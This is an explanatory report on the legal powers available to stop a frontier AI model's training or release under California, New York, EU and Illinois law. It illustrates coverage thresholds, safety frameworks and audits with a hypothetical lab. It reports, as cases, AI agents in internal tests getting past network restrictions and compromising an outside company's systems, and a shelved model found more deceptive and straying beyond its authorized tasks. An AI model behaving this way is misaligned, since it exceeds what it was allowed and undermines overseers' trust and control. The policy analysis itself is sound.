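# Powers of AI regulators to stop a frontier model's training or release

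## The kinds of legal power that could stop a model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. California and New York laws define them as models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Legislators worry that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escape its developer's control, and several governments have passed laws in response.

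Most of the early laws rely on transparency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes transparency requirements in the European Union and California, and says it is too early to assess in detail how the new rules will affect companies' practices or the risks. But a duty to publish a document does not oblige a company to get permission to train or release a model. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, searched forty statutes, standards and company policies for binding requirements to halt an AI system or service, and found them in only seven. The EU's AI Act is one of the seven because it lets the European Commission take a general-purpose model off the market, but the frontier laws of California and New York are not among them. The count somewhat understates the legal power to stop a model, since it includes company policies that aren't binding and leaves out general court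 remedies and older statutes not written for AI. Two of Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026 under export control law, one of those older fields.

### From plan to release, and after

Someone could stop a model at any of five stages. The first is planning, when the developer settles on a design, gathers data and reserves computing power. Nothing dangerous exists yet, and an authority would have little to base an intervention on beyond the size of the planned run. The second is the training run, in which large numbers of chips adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A run of this size needs a data centre and a great deal of electricity, so stopping it is physically simple for anyone with the authority to do so.

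Once training ends, and before the public sees the model, the developer's staff can use it to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. Both state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and they exclude access that serves mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore use a model throughout its own business without deploying it under either law. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) found that governance of this stage "appears absent". Legislators have since added some reporting duties, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) still finds the coverage incomplete. It argues that internal use matters even if every released model is safe, because when a company uses its best model for AI research, choices that no outsider can examine shape the next models and how soon they arrive.

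Harm can also start before release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered those tests.

Release is the fourth and most visible stage, which is probably why so much regulation attaches to it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for licensing, expressed doubt that requiring a licence to release would be enough. Thieves can steal a model before release, or an employee can leak it, and developers often try models out on a small scale before full release, which blurs the line between development and release.

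After release, whether an order can stop a model depends on how the developer released it. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can cut them off within minutes. If the developer published the weights for anyone to download, copies sit on machines it does not control, and an order to the developer cannot stop their use. Perez points out that even a promise to destroy a model is hard to check, because weights can be copied quickly and further training can make a derivative hard to recognise.

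### What an authority can do

The mildest power is to require disclosure. California's SB 53 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a report on each new model "before, or concurrently with" its release. The report covers matters such as intended uses and restrictions, and the largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law sets no waiting period and gives no official the job of reviewing the report and blocking the release.

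The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, but the section that sets out this duty does not call for an official to approve or reject a model. The duty resembles a licence requirement in that no large frontier developer (one whose revenue with affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year) may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement must identify the company, its addresses, its principal owners and some people to contact, but it need not describe the model or its dangers. If a developer fails to file, the state can levy $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, on top of any other penalty.

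Under a prior approval system, an activity is forbidden until an authority permits it, and the developer has to make the case for permission. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out how this could work for AI. The developer first consults the regulator. If the project is at the frontier, the regulator must approve a plan for keeping training safe and secure before training begins. During training, the regulator draws up the requirements for release, and the developer designs experiments to show that the model meets them. If the regulator then approves the model, the developer may release it in a specified setting, with monitoring for the rest of the model's life. The regulator can therefore refuse permission at two points, before training and before release.

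An authority that grants permission can also withdraw it. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the department did not need to prove a case in court first.

An agency can hold a similar power without a permit system. Its stop order takes effect without a judge's approval, and courts review it only afterwards. Perez's purest example is the US aviation regulator's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. The order came within days of the second crash, before any finding of cause, and allowed aircraft already in the air only to complete their flights. It set no end date. Airlines could fly the aircraft again once they had made the corrections the regulator specified, which took until late 2020 to settle. Perez observes that AI governance has no counterpart to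 that whole sequence of halt, investigation, repair and conditional return.

An injunction is a stop order from a court. Someone has to bring the case, and the judge has to find legal grounds for the order. The US Supreme Court held in *Winter* (2008) that a possibility of irreparable harm is not enough to justify a temporary injunction while a case is pending. That standard is awkward to apply to a model nobody has used yet, because the evidence of its dangers consists of forecasts and test results.

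Courts can also block a regulator's order to stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the moratorium, faulting the department for treating every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued a second one to the same effect. The judge called this contempt, but an appeals court disagreed. A regulator that halted all training above some size, without evidence about particular models, could expect a similar challenge.

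Two further powers are usually used late. Under the EU rules, an authority can order removal from the market, which requires a company to stop supplying a product or to take back what it has already supplied. The other power is a fine, which punishes a past breach. In the American state laws, a fine is mostly a civil penalty that the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, has to sue to recover. New York's daily charge for failing to file is an exception, since the state office that receives the filings can impose it without going to court.

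### A price and a prohibition

Even a large fine leaves the decision with the developer, unlike a ban. Many developers will comply to avoid the penalty or a reputation for breaking the law. But in purely financial terms, breaking the rule is profitable whenever the expected gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it. A developer can be penalized under the law for breaking its own published safety rules, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as violating them "remains legally unclear".

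When a liability falls due matters as much as its size. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic study of the race to build artificial general intelligence, points out that a liability due only upon an existential catastrophe deters nobody, since no one would be left to pay it. The liability has to be triggered earlier, for example when a company deploys a system without independent safety certification, and the company should have to set the money aside beforehand, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond. Under those conditions, liability works as a deterrent in the paper's model, because a larger sum means the prize must be more valuable before deployment is worth the risk.

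The state laws pass the first half of this test because they penalize missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and broken safety rules, most of which can occur before anyone is hurt. But the penalties are too small, and the laws require no money up front.

A power to forbid works differently because the authority does not have to guess how much the developer stands to gain. Once the order exists, going ahead is unlawful however large that gain would be. New York briefly had such a rule. The original RAISE Act barred large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", though it left them to judge the risk in the first instance. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the 2026 rewrite removed that prohibition. California retreated earlier. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom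 vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have safety protocols and the means of a full shutdown in place before training began. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists both requirements among the provisions that the bill's successor dropped.

A power to forbid is not always better than a power to fine. A mistaken fine costs a company money, while a mistaken stop also harms its customers and workers, and the harm can outlast the order. Perez cites research estimating that the drilling moratorium led to the loss of roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. An authority may also fail to use its powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Most orders also rely ultimately on the threat of a fine.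 A developer that ignores a European instruction to withdraw its model faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### When the founder controls the board

In practice, the people best placed to stop a model are the ones who built it. If a safety team finds a problem, the chief executive can delay the release. If the chief executive refuses, the board of directors can step in and, if necessary, dismiss the chief executive. That last safeguard is largely missing at a company whose founder controls the board, because the founder can replace directors who object. The founder is often also the chief executive, for whom the safety team works. Some people inside the company may argue persuasively against a release, but none can hold out against the founder for long.

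Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as including the capacity to prevent or interrupt a decision while that can still change the outcome, which is more than the ability to warn, audit or publish. At most AI laboratories, they write, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but "cannot stop anything". They propose two tests for anyone who is supposed to supervise a laboratory: who can fire the supervisor, and who pays. Everyone inside a founder-controlled company fails the first test, because the founder can fire them.

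One proposal would begin with a laboratory publishing who holds each power to stop its work and who can override them, a step it can take alone. A contract would then give someone outside the company the right to halt certain actions, such as a training run above a stated size, and legislation would come last. That order makes sense for a company whose board wants to be bound. But a founder who does not want to be bound can publish and change nothing, decline to sign, or sign and later end the agreement. Large customers, cloud suppliers and key employees can apply pressure, sometimes a lot, but they act in their own interests and have no duty to protect the public. So a public authority may be the only party able to impose a binding stop. In September 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone,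 which suggests that competition would make even a cautious founder hesitate to stop unless forced to.

### Three laws and five questions

Three sets of rules deal with frontier developers directly. California's SB 53 was the first US state law on the safety of frontier models. New York's RAISE Act followed and, after its rewrite, closely tracks SB 53. The EU's AI Act is broader and sets special duties for "models with systemic risk", its category for the most capable general-purpose models. The duties took effect a year before the powers to enforce them, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

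| Law | Adopted | Takes effect | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | California attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; rewritten 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | New York attorney general; an office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2024 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office |

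Whether these laws, or any older one, could stop a model comes down to five questions about each power:

1. Who holds it?
2. What triggers it?
3. At which stage of the model's life does it apply?
4. How fast can it work?
5. What happens if the developer goes ahead anyway?

How quickly an authority can act depends on when it learns of a problem, as well as on how long the legal procedure takes. In the OpenAI incident, the company's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. An outside regulator would have had to wait at least as long to find out, unless it had its own staff inside the company.

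Companies rarely defy an order by openly refusing to comply. When a US court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the resulting sales and showed customers a warning screen. The judge held the company in contempt, and an appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that does not mention the conduct at issue. An AI developer ordered not to "release" a model could try to get around the order in a similar way, for instance by giving a few favoured partners access and calling it testing.

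## Which labs and models the laws cover, and from what moment

Under all three laws, coverage depends mainly on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. That number is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, and developers know it in advance because they have to reserve the chips.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts operations from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" towards its threshold of 10^26. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same definition. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training pushes the model towards whatever scored well. Both laws count every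 operation equally, regardless of numerical precision, so a lab that switches to a coarser number format to get more operations per second from the same chips reaches the threshold sooner.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. Under the Act's preamble, that total includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.

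The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users, and it presumes a high impact on the European market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A designated provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. No official in California or New York has a comparable power, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is outside both state laws whatever it can do.

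### A lab just over the line

Tarn is a hypothetical lab based in California. Its founder holds most of the votes and can replace the board. Tarn had revenue of $200 million last year and plans to sell its next model in New York and Europe. That model has 500 billion parameters (5 × 10^11), and Tarn will train it on 30 trillion tokens (3 × 10^13), the fragments of words that language models process.

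A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model spends about two operations per parameter on making a prediction, and training spends about four more on working out how to adjust the parameters. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts.) For Tarn the sum is:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

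Tarn has used 9 × 10^25 operations so far, which is nine times the EU threshold but 10% below the state threshold. It then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and makes the model a frontier model in both states.

Tarn's lawyers might argue that only the adjustments should count as training, not the generation of attempts. If the lab generates each attempt once and trains on it once, generation takes about two operations per parameter per token and training takes six, so generation makes up a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute. Leaving it out brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26 operations, which is still over the threshold.

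Using less text would be easier. With 26 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion, and the same reinforcement learning, Tarn would finish at 9.8 × 10^25. The model would probably be only slightly worse, and neither state law would cover it. Outsiders would have trouble checking the total, because a lab below the threshold doesn't have to publish a release report, and even the reports required of frontier developers don't have to state the training compute.

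Suppose Tarn goes ahead with the full run on 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At a steady rate, the run takes about 106 days and costs roughly $150 million at $2 per chip per hour.

### What a lab with $200 million in revenue owes

Tarn is a frontier developer but not a large one, because its revenue was under $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Its duties therefore differ considerably from those of a large frontier developer.

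| | Tarn, with $200 million in revenue | The same lab as a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report when it releases a new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Critical safety incidents | Must report them | Must report them |
| False or misleading statements | Forbidden about catastrophic risk | Also forbidden about compliance with its safety framework |
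| Safety framework | Not required | Must publish one and follow it |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | No summaries required | Must send the state regular summaries of its assessments |
| New York disclosure statement | Not required | Must keep one on file |
| Main civil penalty | Does not apply | Applies |

As the last row shows, the main penalty clauses in both states name only large frontier developers, so they don't cover Tarn. If Tarn concealed a critical safety incident, it would break the law in both states, but neither clause would let the attorney general recover a penalty from it. New York's daily charge for not filing a disclosure statement wouldn't apply either, since Tarn has no duty to file one.

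Tarn would have been worse off under New York's original text, which classed developers as large if they had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Tarn's $150 million run would have met that test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced it with California's revenue test.

Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a lab's models might be. A company that has raised billions from investors but has no revenue cannot be a large frontier developer on its own account. The test also lags behind growth, so if Tarn's revenue tripled to $600 million in 2027, the heavier duties would begin only in January 2028.

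Geography matters less for a lab like Tarn. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which would include Tarn's once New Yorkers can use it. Morrison Foerster points out that California's SB 53 has no such limit, so it may reach developers outside California. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, and California has no equivalent exemption.

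### The founder's other companies

Both states add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. Suppose Tarn's founder also controls a logistics company with revenue of $400 million. Because the two companies are under common control, their combined revenue of $600 million makes Tarn a large frontier developer, even though the logistics company has nothing to do with AI.

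The founder can't avoid this by holding the shares personally instead of through a parent company. New York's definition of "person" expressly includes individuals. SB 53 does not define the word, but its ordinary meaning includes individuals.

But neither law defines "control". The term surely includes a majority of the votes and excludes a small stake with no say in management. It is arguable whether a founder who owns 30% of the logistics company and is its largest shareholder controls it. Money that the founder or outside investors put into Tarn isn't revenue, so personal wealth does not trigger the rule. A founder whose fortune is in minority shareholdings might therefore leave Tarn under the lighter duties. Selling control of the logistics company would have the same effect without any change to Tarn's model, though perhaps only from the following year.

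### When coverage begins

In both states a company becomes a frontier developer when it has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or "intends to use", enough computing power to exceed the threshold. Tarn's plan includes the reinforcement learning, so Tarn qualifies on the first day of training. If Tarn had planned to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations and later decided to continue, it would presumably qualify from the moment of that decision. Neither definition applies to a lab that has no earlier frontier model and has not yet started training one.

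It is less clear when a model becomes a frontier model. The definition covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, Tarn's model meets it on about day 97, halfway through the reinforcement learning. Most of the duties concern frontier models, so Tarn could argue that an accident on day 50 did not involve one. That reading fits poorly with the definition of a developer, because nobody could initiate the training of a frontier model if a model only became one near the end.

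Early coverage also has little effect on a lab of Tarn's size. Neither state requires it to tell anyone that training has begun. It has to publish only when it releases the model and report only if there is an incident.

In the EU, Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. Tarn's run passes that figure on about day ten, so the deadline would be day 24 at the latest. But the two weeks should start earlier, because Tarn knows from its own plans that the run will pass the threshold, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines call for providers to estimate total compute before the main run begins. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a lab that has not yet offered the model in Europe.

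Tarn must notify the Commission but does not need its permission to carry on training. If Tarn fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model once it learns that the model exists. European law has no revenue threshold here, so Tarn would have the same basic duties as Google or OpenAI. It would have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

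### Frontier models below the line

Tarn's model is hypothetical, but a leading lab has reported training real models below the state threshold. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

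*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. Anthropic and the states therefore count the main components the same way. Without the clarification, a reader could take the figure to cover pretraining alone, because the article is largely about pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. A figure for pretraining alone would have little bearing on the state laws, since Tarn's model also looks safely below the line until reinforcement learning is counted.

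Neither state law mentions the operations a lab uses to generate synthetic data, or to train a large model whose outputs then train a smaller one. The EU counts at least the operations used for synthetic data, so the same model could have a higher total under EU rules than under California's.

The state laws still cover Anthropic despite the disclosure. A company becomes a frontier developer with one model over the line, and Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million. Kaplan's statement covered only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, guesses that the Fable and Mythos models used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. But the duties apply model by model, so for a Claude model below the line, Anthropic owes no release report under either law and need not include the model in its safety framework. California encourages developers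 to report incidents involving such models but does not require it.

The problem will probably grow as training methods improve. Nesov estimates that methods new in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. If that is right, a lab could use about 10^26 operations to match a model that took 3 × 10^26. The laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model with the same capabilities could fall outside them within a year or so.

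Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models since June 2026. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals, though outsiders can't check the comparison because labs usually keep their training compute secret. Trimming the text would not get Tarn below 10^25, since it would have to cut its total by about 90%. But if the lower threshold applied only to large developers, it would not cover Tarn unless the founder's logistics company counted.

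McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state found the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A lower compute threshold might not have changed that, because most of the law's categories of reportable incident also require death, injury or very large losses.

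McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run. That is sensible for deciding whether to allow a release, but less useful before training, when the planned compute is nearly all a regulator has to go on. The EU's low automatic threshold, combined with a power to designate models below it, works better than a single high threshold, though the Commission has to notice a model before it can designate it.

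California may widen its coverage soon. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations, published in November, that include baseline standards for all AI companies. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature from January to implement them.

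## Published safety frameworks and release reports

The heaviest duty that California and New York place on large frontier developers is to follow safety frameworks the developers write themselves. Under section 22757.12 of California's SB 53, these developers must write a framework, put it into practice, comply with it and publish it where people can easily find it. Most leading labs already had one, but a lab that broke its own safety policy in 2025 risked bad publicity and perhaps a claim that it had misled its customers. Since January 2026, the requirement to comply has made the breach itself a violation of California law, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty for it.

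This approach became law partly because it requires little that the big labs weren't already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that match industry practice passed.

### What a framework has to cover

A framework deals with catastrophic risk. Both states define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

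SB 53 lists ten topics that the framework must address, and four of them bear directly on whether a model goes out. The developer must describe:

- how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them
- how it applies mitigations in response to the results
- how it reviews both when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally"
- how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations

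The other topics include cybersecurity for unreleased weights, incident response and internal governance.

Section 1421 of the rewritten RAISE Act (New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026)) covers the same ten topics as California's law in slightly firmer language. It asks a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California asks how the developer "approaches" it. Neither state requires an outside test. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls the item on third parties "a self-described policy commitment".

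New York could tighten its version without new legislation. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the Act "as needed", a broad power that SB 53 does not give the agency overseeing it. The department's AI office could, for example, require labs to send it their frameworks. It probably could not impose a waiting period before release, because the Act lets a developer publish its report when it releases the model.

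### A precise promise and a vague one

Suppose the founder's logistics company counts towards Tarn's revenue, so Tarn is a large frontier developer and needs a framework. Its lawyers prepare two drafts. Under the first, Tarn will not release a model that scores above 20 on a particular test of how much it helps with biological weapons until an outside laboratory confirms that the safeguards work. Under the second, Tarn will consider its test results and adopt whatever mitigations it judges appropriate.

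The new model scores 27. If Tarn adopted the first draft, it would break the law by releasing the model without the laboratory's confirmation. The second draft would let Tarn release it without that confirmation, as long as it had considered the score and done something in response. New York's phrase "in detail" might rule out the second draft, but California's wording probably doesn't.

The law can penalize a lab for breaking a precise promise in the safety documents it publishes, so the lab's lawyers have a reason to prefer vaguer wording. Customers, staff and journalists who read these documents put some pressure on labs to be precise, but vague language is already common. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) gives the example of "we may also solicit external expert input", a promise that no auditor could find a lab to have broken.

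Tarn can also avoid being held to the first draft by rewriting it. Both states require a developer to review its framework at least once a year, and neither limits how often the developer can change it. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Neither law sets a standard for the justification or requires an official to approve it.

On a literal reading, Tarn could raise its threshold from 20 to 30 on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. An attorney general might argue that the published version binds the company until a new one replaces it. The release report would also be a problem for Tarn, because it has to summarize the risk assessments and their results. A careful lawyer would therefore advise Tarn to publish the new framework on the day of the release. This would make the change visible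 but delay the model only by the time needed to write a few paragraphs.

### The release report and the ban on false statements

Much of the release report is routine information, such as the developer's website and the languages the model supports. A large frontier developer must also summarize its risk assessments and report their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may report that it used no outside evaluators, unless its framework promised some.

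A substantially modified model needs a new report, but the developer sets its own criteria for what counts as substantial and must explain them in its framework. It can put all the required information in the system card, the technical document that labs commonly publish with a new model. It can also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what it removed and why.

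Two bans on false statements prohibit a lab from making up the contents of these documents. One covers statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and the other covers statements about compliance with the framework. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

The ban that covers catastrophic risk extends beyond the documents that the law requires, and could cover a blog post or an interview with the chief executive. If Tarn announced that its model posed no serious biological risk while its own staff had recorded the score of 27, the attorney general would have a good case even if nobody had been hurt. But if Tarn truthfully published the 27 and released the model anyway, it would not violate the ban or, if its framework were loose enough, any other part of the section.

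### The European Code of Practice

The EU's closest equivalent requires more on paper. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, explains how. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

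For each risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers, based at least on what the model can do, and justifies how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. The criteria must include a safety margin. A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable, a rule that neither American state has. Otherwise, it must first reduce the risks and, where necessary, hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

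| | California and New York | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Every large frontier developer | Providers that sign |
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The developer | The developer, within the Code's criteria |
| Going ahead despite a failed threshold | Depends on the developer's framework | Not allowed until the risk is acceptable |
| Report on a new model | To the public, by the moment of release | To the AI Office, normally by the moment of release |
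| Changes to the framework | Published with reasons within 30 days | Sent to the AI Office within five business days |

The Code requires tiers to be measurable, so Tarn could not adopt its second draft. Tarn would also have to explain to the AI Office in its model report why it considered a score of 27 acceptable and when that reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office would see the report unredacted.

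The European timing is no stricter, though. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a provider acting in good faith can send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and complete the rest within 15 more business days. The full report can thus arrive three weeks after launch, later than California would allow for its much less detailed one. A signatory must finalize the framework itself at least two weeks before release and send it to the AI Office within five business days, which gives officials about a week to review it and ask questions. The Code doesn't require the provider to answer them before launch.

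Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can point to it as evidence that they meet the Act's requirements, while other companies have to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. All five have the same duties under the Act, so Meta still has to manage a model's risks before releasing it, though it can argue about what that involves.

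The lab still makes the first judgment on what counts as acceptable. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, a commentary on the EU's new enforcement powers, Martino Lena (2026) points out that a provider decides what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels it to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would make frameworks easier to compare, but it would not help much with a lab that openly makes bad choices. In that case, the Commission would have to disagree with the lab and use its own powers under the Act.

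### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

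SB 53, which had been in force for less than two months, did not prevent Anthropic from changing its promise to pause. The Act requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews risks before a release, but it doesn't require a promise to pause. If the promise had been part of Anthropic's framework under the Act, the company would only have needed to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

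Anthropic may not have owed even that, because in December 2025 it had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Any lab can put what the statute requires in one document and its more ambitious promises in another, and only the first becomes binding under the duty to comply. The ban on misleading statements covers both documents, but openly withdrawing a promise doesn't mislead anyone.

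The change drew public criticism. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the statement's organizers cited the February decision. Disclosure worked roughly as intended, since outsiders saw the change and objected, but they had no means of reversing it.

Anthropic's position is a little different in Europe because it has signed the Code. Regardless of its current policy, it has agreed not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable, and the Code makes no exception for when a competitor is about to release a riskier model. Anthropic still writes the criteria for unacceptable risk, but it would have to justify looser ones to the AI Office.

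### OpenAI shelves a model

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

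A company's own standards can stop a release, even when the model is a flagship product and competition is close. It is harder to tell how much the law contributed. No California official could have blocked the launch, and New York's Act was not yet in force. But if the failed standard was part of OpenAI's framework under SB 53, releasing the model would have been unlawful, which is a useful argument for a safety team to be able to make to a chief executive. If the standard was only internal, the decision was voluntary, as it would have been in 2025.

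OpenAI could have relaxed the standard. A founder who controls a lab like Tarn could quickly order the same change, and the safety team would then lose its legal argument.

The case also exposes a gap in the reporting duty. Section 22757.12 requires a release report only when a developer releases a model, so it did not require OpenAI to publish the failed results. The public learned of them because the company and journalists chose to disclose them. Neither state forbids a lab to keep using a failed model internally after shelving its release, though a large developer's framework must describe how it reviews risks before extensive internal use.

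### Auditors in Illinois

A binding safety framework is of limited use if nobody can find out whether the lab follows it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to start from press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's own suspicions.

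Illinois has tried to fix this with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law mostly copies those of the other two states but adds an annual audit by an independent third party. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

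The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. According to Latham & Watkins, the report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority.

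The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy, so the officials who might bring a case initially can't see the redacted parts either.

NYU Stern describes the audit as relatively modest because it checks whether a lab follows its own framework, not whether the safeguards are good enough. An auditor could report that Tarn broke its own limit of 20 by releasing a model that scored 27. The auditor would have no reason to object if the limit had been 30 all along, and would have almost nothing to check under Tarn's vaguer draft.

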